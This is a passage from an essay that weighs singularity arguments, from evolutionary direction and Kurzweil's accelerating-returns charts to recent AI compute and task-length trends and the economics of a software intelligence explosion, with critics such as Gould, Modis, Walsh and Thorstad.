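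Medawar did accept that a fertilised human egg contains richer genetic instructions than a bacterium, and that biologists can describe the difference as information content, as long as they do not confuse it with consciousness. Kurzweil also speaks of information, as do Gillings and colleagues. But the amount of information in a genome is a poor guide to intelligence. The largest plant genome that Gillings and colleagues cite has about 258 billion base pairs, some forty times their figure for a human.

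### Does evolution have a direction?

The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that progress in the history of life is an illusion. Life began about as simple as it could be, so even aimless change would produce some complex organisms.

In a toy model of this effect, many lineages start at level 0 and each moves up or down one level at random, with equal chances, except that a lineage at level 0 stays there when it would have moved down. After 100 moves, the average lineage is at about level 7.5, and roughly three in a thousand are at level 30 or higher, even though no lineage ever had a better than even chance of moving up. Level 0 is still the most common level. In Gould's account, bacteria correspond to level 0. They have been the most common organisms throughout life's history, and they live almost everywhere.

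Turchin and Joslyn concede part of this. They write that life grows like a pyramid whose base widens as its top rises, and that single-celled and primitive many-celled organisms still make up most of life's mass. (Land plants weigh more, but bacteria are far more numerous.) They also expect only a small part of humanity to join the super-beings, while the rest live on as "human plankton". This is a fair reply to Gould, because a theory of stages only requires the top to rise. But in the toy model, the leading lineage is as likely to fall as to rise at its next move, so its past rise is no reason to expect another.

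Fossils can help to show whether real lineages behave like the model. The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea distinguished passive trends, in which lineages merely spread out from a lower limit of complexity, from driven trends, in which lineages tend to become more complex throughout the range. In a driven trend, the minimum should usually rise too, and descendants should more often than not be more complex than their ancestors. In the early 1990s, McShea compared the backbones of ancestral and descendant mammals, measuring complexity by the differences between vertebrae, and found no bias towards an increase. Measures like this partly answer Medawar because they let scientists quantify complexity, though only one aspect at a time.

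McShea's later work gives more support to the idea that evolution has a direction. In *Biology's First Law* (2010), McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon argued that the parts of an organism tend to become more different from one another unless something keeps them alike, because random changes build up separately in each part. Complexity would then tend to increase even without selection. But by complexity they mean only how much the parts differ, so an animal with legs of unequal length counts as more complex than one with a matched pair, though it is no more intelligent.

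Heylighen gives a different argument that evolution has a direction. Selection eliminates variants and so reduces uncertainty, and information in the technical sense is a reduction of uncertainty. Evolving systems therefore accumulate knowledge about how to survive in their surroundings. Heylighen adds that greater complexity and intelligence tend to come with this knowledge, but that does not follow. In one of Spiegelman's test-tube experiments, selection for rapid copying left RNA molecules that were better adapted to the test tube but simpler, having lost 83 per cent of their original length.

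Culture has a clearer direction than biological evolution, as Gould accepted, because people can deliberately keep improvements and pass them on. This makes further technological progress easier to predict, but it weakens the claim that a single process runs from cells to computers. Medawar rejected that claim when he criticised the biologist Julian Huxley, who saw genetic evolution and the "psychosocial evolution" of mankind as episodes of one continuous process. Turchin and Joslyn also say that conscious effort took over from natural selection once human society appeared.

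Brain size illustrates the difference. Weber (2023), in *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, gives average braincase volumes of 454 millilitres for the earliest human relatives and 1,443 for Neanderthals and modern humans. Among modern humans, however, the average was about 4 per cent lower after 75,000 years ago than before, even as art and ornaments became more common.

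### Where one stage ends and the next begins

Brains could not have evolved without genes, and computers could not have been built without brains, but a stage can be necessary for the next without leading to it. Most organisms with DNA have never had brains and show no sign of evolving them. The chain looks directed because the people who drew it started from themselves and worked backwards.

The boundaries between stages also depend on the timescale. Weber points out that there is no objective scale for how much change, in how short a time, counts as a leap.

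Kurzweil anticipated the charge that he had picked events to suit his conclusion, so he combined fifteen lists of turning points, from sources including Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, and found the same acceleration in the combined data. That is a reasonable answer, though all the lists come from modern humans with similar interests. But it doesn't support the six epochs, because Kurzweil describes the trend as smooth, and a smooth trend has no breaks to mark where one epoch ends and another begins.

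Weber looked for breaks in data on the braincase volumes of 193 fossils. A scatterplot showed two changes of slope, which a regression dated to about 2.1 million and 113,000 years ago. Weber links them to the spread of tools and the rise of symbolic behaviour. The fossil data end 10,000 years ago, so they cannot support the two later stages in Weber's scheme: "Evolution 4.0", the deliberate use of technology to alter the human gene pool, and "Evolution 5.0", the complete displacement of biological humans.

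Weber and Kurzweil start from similar histories of growing intelligence, but Weber's account leads to genetic engineering and then possibly replacement, while Kurzweil's leads to a merger. Information processing could keep increasing under either outcome, so its increase by itself gives no reason to expect one over the other.

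## The argument that evolution and technology are speeding up

Kurzweil expects the merger within decades because he thinks evolution speeds itself up. Under his law of accelerating returns, each stage of evolution produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses to go faster. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, he concludes that "the rate of progress of an evolutionary process increases exponentially over time". He applies the law to both life and technology.

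### Tools that make better tools

The mechanism is easiest to see in engineering. Kurzweil recalls on Edge that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and built them with screwdrivers and wire. By the time he was writing, designers set some high-level parameters and computers worked out twelve intermediate levels of the design.

Kurzweil (2006) argues that biological evolution has sped up too. The Cambrian explosion, in which the animal body plans appeared, took ten million years and was a hundred times faster than the stage before it. Homo sapiens then evolved in a few hundred thousand years. The mechanism behind the speedup is less clear in these cases, because new body plans were not used to make primates the way tools are used to make new technology. The best biological examples of one change speeding up later ones are probably changes to inheritance itself, such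 as sex, which brings together useful mutations from different lineages.

In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil put the feedback into equations. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V is the computing power that a dollar buys. If V is proportional to W, and W increases at a rate proportional to V, then W increases at a rate proportional to itself, so it grows exponentially. If spending on computing also rises exponentially, the result is double exponential growth. Neither kind of growth becomes infinite on any date, and Kurzweil accepts in *The Singularity Is Near* that growth rates will remain finite, though high enough for the growth to look vertical.

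The equations assume that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge. But discoveries may get harder as people use up the easy ones. If the effort per discovery rose in proportion to what people already knew, the added difficulty would cancel out the growth in computing, and knowledge would grow by the same amount each year.

Kurzweil estimates that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or changes in basic technical approach, doubles every decade. After ten doublings the rate is 1,024 times as high, so he expects about a thousand times as much progress in the twenty-first century as in the twentieth. He also writes that repeating the twentieth century's progress would take only fourteen years from 2000, and repeating it again would take seven. If the rate doubles every decade, the next two repeats would take about 4.7 and 3.5 years, and the total time would grow without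 limit. If each repeat instead took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into 28 years.

### The countdown chart

Kurzweil's best-known evidence is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". Its milestones run from the origin of life through complex cells, mammals, upright walking, speech, farming and printing to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the first life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

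If the line falls by one power of ten for each power of ten on the horizontal axis, the interval between each milestone and the next is always the same fraction of the earlier milestone's age. If that fraction is a half, a milestone 2,000 years ago was followed by others 1,000, 500 and 250 years ago, and so on. The intervals of 1,000, 500, 250 and so on add up to 2,000 years, so infinitely many milestones fit into that time. The first ten intervals take 1,998 years, and the twentieth lasts about 17 hours. In general, if the first interval is a and each one is r times the last, with r below 1, the sum is a/(1 − r).

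That is hyperbolic growth. Intervals can also shrink without leading to a final date. For example, dividing 1,000 years by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on gives intervals of 1,000, 500, about 333 and 250 years, and so on, and their sum eventually exceeds any number. In that case the number of milestones grows roughly exponentially.

Kurzweil's chart therefore doesn't match his equations, which have no special date. The chart's horizontal axis counts back from the present, so its straight line reaches infinite speed in the present, which was 2005 when the book appeared. Kurzweil's own date was 2045, which he got from a separate forecast of computing power.

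### Formulas that contain a date

The most famous formula of this kind concerns population. In *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, published in Science in 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years. With t as the year, their formula for the number of people was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

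The calculated population becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, which gives the date in the paper's title. In most species, crowding lowers the percentage growth rate. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people can communicate and cooperate against the hazards of nature, so a larger human population can grow at a higher percentage rate.

| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
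|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For three decades the real population was ahead of the formula, so anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the prediction was holding. But the percentage growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, at a little over 2 per cent a year, and it is now below 1 per cent, mainly because families in most of the world chose to have fewer children. On Friday, 13 November 2026, the date predicted for doomsday, a little over eight billion people were alive. The hyperbola had fitted many centuries of data, but percentage growth began to slow within a few years of its publication.

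The Russian physicist Alexander Panov applied similar mathematics to milestones. In a 2005 paper he listed about twenty turning points, from the origin of life to the information revolution, and fitted their dates with

tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ

Here tₙ is the date of the nth turning point, T is about four billion years, and α is about 2.7, so each phase is roughly 2.7 times shorter than the one before. The turning points converge on t*, which Panov placed in the early twenty-first century.

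Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social change, reanalysed Panov's list in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), along with a list of 28 milestones from Kurzweil's book. He fitted a curve to each list, with y as the number of milestones per year in year t. The best fits, both almost perfect, were close to y = 2/(2029 − t) for Kurzweil's list and y = 1.9/(2027 − t) for Panov's. By the first formula, milestones came about once a century in 1829 and once a decade in 2009, and they should come once a year in 2027.

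Korotayev was struck that two independently compiled lists and a population formula from 1960 all pointed to the late 2020s, and he took this as a sign of a real regularity in the growth of complexity on Earth. He read the date as the point where the pace of change stops rising and begins a long decline, as population growth already had, and did not expect a leap to superhuman speed. Fitting curves to past data cannot show whether he or Kurzweil is right, because both readings are consistent with the same data.

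### The same chart drawn in 1500

A more basic objection is that the straight line may come from how people remember history. The writer Kevin Kelly made a related point in the title of his 2006 essay, *The Singularity Is Always Near*.

Part of the pattern results from the choice of axes. The milestone after an event must also be in the past, so the interval between them cannot be longer than the event's age. For example, an event 100 years ago cannot be followed by a milestone 1,000 years later. Every point must therefore lie on or below the diagonal where the interval equals the event's age, and recent events can have only short intervals after them.

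The ancient end could hold short intervals only if the list recorded the distant past in fine detail, and no list does, because evidence disappears with time and old events seem less distinct. A typical author may name several turning points from the past century, several from the past thousand years and several from the past million. That habit alone produces a straight line. Suppose one equally important thing has happened every year for a million years. If a historian picks out the events of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years ago, and keeps doubling to about a million, the list has 21 entries, and each interval is half as long as the one before it, moving toward the present. The chart would show perfect acceleration even though the rate of events never changed.

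If this is what happens, the line should appear no matter what year the chart is drawn. A chart drawn in 1500, using today's approximate dates for the older events, should also show it.

| Event | Years before 1500 | Years to next event |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | 11,000 | 6,300 |
| Writing | 4,700 | 2,000 |
| Widespread ironworking | 2,700 | 1,300 |
| Paper | 1,400 | 750 |
| Gunpowder | 650 | 430 |
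| Mechanical clocks | 220 | 170 |
| Printing press in Europe | 50 | 42 |
| Columbus reaches America | 8 | |

The intervals fall from 6,300 years to 42, and each is between about two fifths and five sixths of the event's age. On logarithmic axes the points lie close to a straight line. If each interval is half the one before, the intervals still to come add up to the last one observed, so the scholar of 1500 could have predicted a singularity for about 1534. The same rule applied to Kurzweil's last interval, the fourteen years from the personal computer to the Web, gives a date in the mid-2000s, around the time he published the chart.

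Kurzweil's chart also shows how later authors leave out earlier developments. It has no milestone between ancient city-states and printing, omitting ironworking, paper, gunpowder and clocks, although anyone in 1500 would have had good reason to include them.

A further problem is that seven milestones in the biological half of the chart are successively narrower groups in the classification of one species: the class Mammalia, the primates, the superfamily Hominoidea, the family Hominidae, the genus Homo, Homo sapiens and Homo sapiens sapiens. A group cannot be older than the wider group that contains it. A beetle specialist could draw up a similar list, from the first insects down to one living subspecies of beetle, and find the milestones getting closer together towards the present.

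Combining fifteen lists, as Kurzweil did, does not solve these problems, because it removes only errors that differ from author to author. All the authors look back from about the same year, so the errors this causes remain in the combined list.

Despite this objection, it is reasonable to believe that technological change is much faster now than in the Stone Age. Archaeologists have dated stone tools and compared their shapes, and found that hand axes changed little over more than a million years. No technology in wide use today has gone even a thousand years unchanged and without rivals. World population also grew ever faster for centuries, and the evidence for that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of which events mattered. The objection undermines only the precise law and the date that the milestone charts add.

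### Whether the pace has already peaked

The 28 milestones in Kurzweil's book came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who drew nearly the opposite conclusion from them. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) grouped the entries from thirteen lists into the 28 milestones and assumed that all were equally important, so a shorter interval after a milestone meant that complexity was growing faster. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve and preferred the logistic, which implied that the growth of complexity was already at its fastest and would now slow down.

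Modis noted an odd consequence of his method, which is that if complexity is halfway to its ceiling, the universe is about halfway through its life. His result also depends heavily on the assumption that all milestones are equally important. If the transistor mattered half as much as the first complex cells, the recent growth in complexity would be half as fast. The objection about memory applies to Modis's list as well as Kurzweil's, since a bias that creates a false acceleration will also distort a logistic fit.

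Modis sharply criticized how Kurzweil used such data. He accused Kurzweil of mistaking a logistic curve for an exponential, and of seeing a "knee" where an exponential has none. Kurzweil does write that technology is reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable and then explosive. The fifteen lists are also not fully independent, since the chart's legend credits two of them to Modis.

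Modis wrote in 2021 that if the exponential trend had continued, the previous twenty years should have produced about five milestones as important as the internet, the structure of DNA, the transistor or nuclear energy, but he could not find one. A defender of the trend could answer that people often recognise milestones late and that ChatGPT came out the following year, though that would be only one of the five expected.

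Jonathan Huebner, a US Navy physicist, counted innovations instead of picking out a few great ones. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), he took about 7,200 entries from a reference book on the history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate per person peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to about seven innovations per billion people a year, the same as in 1600. On Huebner's curve, the rate would fall to its Dark Ages level in about 2024.

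A yearly rate of seven innovations per billion people meant about four innovations in 1600, when there were perhaps 550 million people, and about 45 in 2005, when there were about 6.5 billion. The total had therefore risen more than tenfold, and it is the better guide to how fast the world changes because an invention can spread to everyone. Huebner's figure is still a problem for Kurzweil's mechanism, because if every new tool made the next invention easier, each person should have been producing more inventions than before.

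The futurist John Smart replied in 2005 that much innovation now happens inside machines, where the compilers of reference books don't notice it. A phone contains thousands of improvements to chips and software, but a historian may record it as one event. This is a fair criticism of any count, but a count that misses most innovations can't show that innovation is speeding up either. The forecast for 2024 looks wrong after recent advances in AI, though only a new count using Huebner's rules could settle it.

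### Computing power and the length of tasks

Recent measurements of AI avoid some of these problems because nobody has to judge which events were historic. They can show whether progress in AI, the technology at the centre of the claim, is speeding up now. They cover only a few years, so they cannot confirm a law about billions of years.

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold a year, doubling in less than five months. Sales of new computing power are therefore growing exponentially, but more slowly than in 2023. If growth were hyperbolic, the doubling time would have become shorter. Epoch AI also found signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant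 and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

These figures reflect both better chips and more spending. Epoch AI reports, for example, that the total computing power of one type of AI chip shipped by the manufacturer Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65 per cent, so the average chip was only about 21 per cent more powerful. Kurzweil's law is about how much computing a dollar buys, so rising sales are weaker evidence for it than falling prices would be. If sales of computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, quarterly sales would be about 9,500 times higher after ten years, and buyers could hardly pay for that unless computing became vastly cheaper.

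The other widely cited measure is the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to do it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for two hours.

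METR (2026) put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. The recent pace has been faster. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated it at tenfold a year, or a doubling in about 3.6 months, after METR revised its set of tasks. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies can quickly raise the share of their computing budget that goes to reinforcement learning only while that share is small.

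The latest models have also been hard to measure. In January, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about twelve hours, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with anything from almost no improvement to a thirteenfold one. The interval was wide because the model could already do most of the tasks in the set. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, suggested in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete, and METR warned in May that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

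METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. The November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker where success depends on judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

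Task length is therefore growing exponentially, and probably faster than it did before 2024. Hyperbolic growth would require the doubling time to keep shrinking, which a single speed-up does not establish. METR compared the curves on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. It also rejected a logistic curve because it saw no slowdown, and noted that small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. However, that comparison ended before much of the recent speed-up.

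Evidence from real work is more mixed than evidence from METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside AI companies to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. His estimates are about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart imply lengths more than thirty times as great. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

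The growth looks faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents completed an estimated 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks by October. The agents did better on tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could complete at that level of reliability more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true if AI is improving at long tasks faster than it is becoming reliable on short ones.

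The strongest recent sign of acceleration comes from an index of benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

Whether any of this counts as accelerating intelligence depends on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. Time horizons are measured in hours, but going from one hour to two may not be the same improvement as going from ten to eleven, or from ten to twenty. METR's trend curves steeply upwards when plotted in hours, but it is a straight line when plotted in doublings. On that second scale, the models have improved at a steady pace, apart from one change of speed.

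## Whether self-improving machines would run away, and what computer scientists object

People have done most of the research behind AI's progress so far. In an intelligence explosion, AI would take over that research, and each improvement would bring the next one sooner. If this feedback is strong, Vinge's superhuman minds could follow within a few years of machines that match human researchers. If it is weak, they could take many decades or never arrive.

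### The argument and its premises

The idea of an intelligence explosion predates the 1966 paper that made it famous. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, expected an "explosion" as soon as people had a machine good enough to design a better one. A machine that is better at design than the people who built it should be able to improve on their work, including itself. But the first improvement could be tiny, and later ones could be even smaller.

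The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, set out the argument in three premises:

- There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
- If so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- If so, there will soon be superintelligence, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

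Each premise assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. Chalmers uses the word "defeater" for anything that does stop them, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go on. He allows centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step.

Chalmers argues that human-level AI is possible because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it faster with foresight. Whether AI can go beyond human level depends on the method used to create it. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain neuron by neuron has a similar limit, since a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning is more promising because people can improve the algorithm or extend the training.

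A merger of human and machine could also start the process. Chalmers counts brains with implants as artificial, so an enhanced person cleverer than anyone alive today would satisfy the second premise. That person might then find further enhancements. But Chalmers suspects that any system with a biological core would be at best the first stage of an explosion, because neurons are slow and the brain's structure may limit what it can do.

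The step to superintelligence repeats Good's reasoning. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, reaching it takes 49 generations. For the gains to continue at that rate, every gain in intelligence must bring at least an equal percentage gain in the ability to design intelligence. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. If a gain of 10 per cent led to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

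However, the argument does not strictly need proportionality. If the first gain were 10 per cent and later gains were a half, a third, a quarter of that first gain, and so on, intelligence would eventually pass any level, but it would take more than 600 generations to double. It therefore matters how fast the returns diminish and how long each generation takes.

Chalmers separates this argument from the "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. In a speed explosion, machines think faster but need not become more intelligent. Suppose that machine researchers need two years of their own thinking time to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years, but they then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and the infinite series is over in four years.

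### How strong the feedback has to be

Current versions of the argument mostly concern software. Better software lets the same computers run more or better AI researchers, who then improve the software again. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled and the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and all the doublings together fit within eight months. If the number triples each time, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

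Economists describe the same contest with two exponents, as does Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to research effort. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, for example, doubling the effort raises the pace by only 41 per cent. The exponent β expresses how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves.

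Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and measure A so that doubling it is as useful as doubling the number of AI researchers. Then R is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling | Time until software is 1,000 times better | Time until it is a million times better |
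|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 0.87 times the last | 35 months | 43 months |
| 0 | Same as the last | 5 years | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times the last | 10 years | 50 years |

When λ − β is +0.2, all the doublings together take 46 months, so growth is hyperbolic. At −0.2 there is no explosion, but software still becomes a thousand times better in ten years, which could also transform the world, though more slowly.

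### Estimates of the returns

Researchers usually report the ratio r = λ/β, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. An explosion requires r above 1. People can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing improvements in software with growth in the number of human researchers. Ho and Whitfill (2025) did this for several areas of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and Tadepalli compares their results with others. The last column of the table assumes that λ is 1.

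| What is improving | Source | Central r | Range | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Epoch AI | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |
| Efficiency of running AI models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |
| AI software, with growing hardware | Eth and Davidson | None given | 1–4 | 1.00 to 0.59 |
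| AI software, with fixed hardware | Eth and Davidson | None given | 0.5–2 | 2.00 to 0.71 |

The central estimates for computer vision and chess nearly match the +0.2 and −0.2 cases above, so one would predict an explosion if AI research went like vision research and a fizzle if it went like chess research. Language models are the most relevant precedent, and their estimate is the most favourable to an explosion.

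The historical data also have a bias that is hard to remove. Researchers had more computers every year, so some of the progress that the estimates credit to their ideas may have come from the extra hardware. Eth and Davidson therefore halve their range when hardware is fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that work better at larger scale, and that most software progress may come from better data. The gains from scale would stop if the stock of computers were fixed.

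Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values for the inputs and got an explosion in 49 per cent of them, but warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on noisy data and a simplified model. More precise data on how quickly AI is becoming cheaper to run would resolve more of the uncertainty than data on all the other inputs together.

### Can AI improve AI?

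The AI researcher Toby Walsh made the best-known case against a runaway from within computer science. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but thought that we might have to program much of it "painfully ourselves". Yampolskiy, in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), answered Walsh point by point and reached similar conclusions, but thought a singularity more likely.

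Walsh argues that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. This is a good objection to the speed explosion, but *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) replies that machines could also have better ways of representing problems. Thinking faster would also help a mathematician far more than a dog, and current models are not like Walsh's dog. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could manage only tasks that take seconds.

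Walsh also doubts that human intelligence is a tipping point, because it is just one level on a scale that runs from cockroaches upwards. Advocates reply that humans are the first animals able to design intelligence. Walsh finds this circular, because it assumes people are clever enough to build a machine that can take over from them. In 2016 there was little evidence either way, but people can now look at how much AI research machines are doing.

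One of the strongest objections, in Walsh's view, was that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. He noted that deep learning had improved speech recognition without improving deep learning itself. People had made every advance in the algorithms, but this is no longer true. Chan and colleagues report that in August Anthropic's AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March.

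AI has also become better at deciding what to try next. According to Chan and colleagues, in some situations it predicts more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. On one AI safety research problem, AI working on its own has found better solutions than experts did.

Other parts of a researcher's job still need people. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They also conclude that AI has not yet raised productivity enough for an explosion, although they think newer systems are getting close. Several of the paper's authors work at AI companies, which know the most about this but also have an interest in the answer. Walsh's claim that machines do not improve machine learning is out of date, but it is still reasonable to doubt, as he does,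 that they will run away.

### Does each gain pay for the next?

The philosopher David Thorstad goes further than Walsh and thinks it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence. He disputes the assumption that growth then stays very fast while intelligence increases by several orders of magnitude.

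Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Because the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, using AI researchers would not remove it.

This objection shows that β is above zero, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. In one of Thorstad's own examples, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so companies needed about eighteen times as much effort, or a little over four doublings, to keep up Moore's law. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. So r was about 5 even though ideas became much harder to find. Eth and Davidson give similar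 figures for hardware, though they caution that manufacturing experience and economies of scale account for some of the improvement.

Progress in chips did not run away, because people still had to do most of the research and build the factories. The case for runaway improvement in AI software is that machines could do nearly all of the work this time.

Thorstad's stronger objection is that fast growth at one moment is no evidence that it will last. Chalmers had defended proportionality by arguing that Alan Turing's design ability was only slightly greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design, since many of Turing's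 more intelligent contemporaries could not have designed a computer.

The estimates of r are better evidence than the Turing example, but they don't fully answer Thorstad's objection. In the +0.2 case, progress becomes ten times as fast only after software has become 100,000 times better. Returns would have to stay high throughout that improvement, while the data cover only a decade or so of much smaller improvements. At the central estimate for language models, software would need to become only about 130 times better for the same speedup. Thorstad's objection is therefore serious if r is just above 1 and much weaker if r is close to 2.

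Automation could also speed up progress whatever the value of r. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands. If research effort rose a thousandfold, the pace would immediately rise about 32-fold with λ at 0.5, or fourfold with λ at 0.2. If r were below 1, the pace would then slow again, but much progress could come first.

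Thorstad's other evidence is that performance improves much more slowly than hardware. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. This is partly because chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means expected odds of ten to one, and 800 points means a hundred to one, so steady gains in points are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Weather forecasts are a better example for Thorstad because their gains are measured in days of extra warning, which is a linear scale.

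In 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves gave a different reason to expect a slowdown, which Walsh quotes. They argued that the more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. They called this the complexity brake and expected it to slow progress towards understanding the mind. But AI companies have built very capable systems without first understanding the mind. Machines can also handle large stores of specialised knowledge more easily than people can, as Thorstad accepts. The brake may still slow AI progress in another way, since the inner workings of large AI models are themselves complex and poorly understood.

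Both sides agree that there must be some limit to how far machines can improve on fixed hardware. Walsh sees no reason why that limit should be far above human intelligence. Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just short of that limit. Eth and Davidson give more specific evidence of room for improvement. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while growing up, and in early 2025 companies were already using nearly 10²⁶ to train the largest models. Matching the brain's efficiency would make training about a hundred times as efficient, or six to seven doublings. Walsh also points out that some problems are too hard for any computer, however fast, but a machine could be far better than people at research without being able to solve them.

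### What could hold up the research

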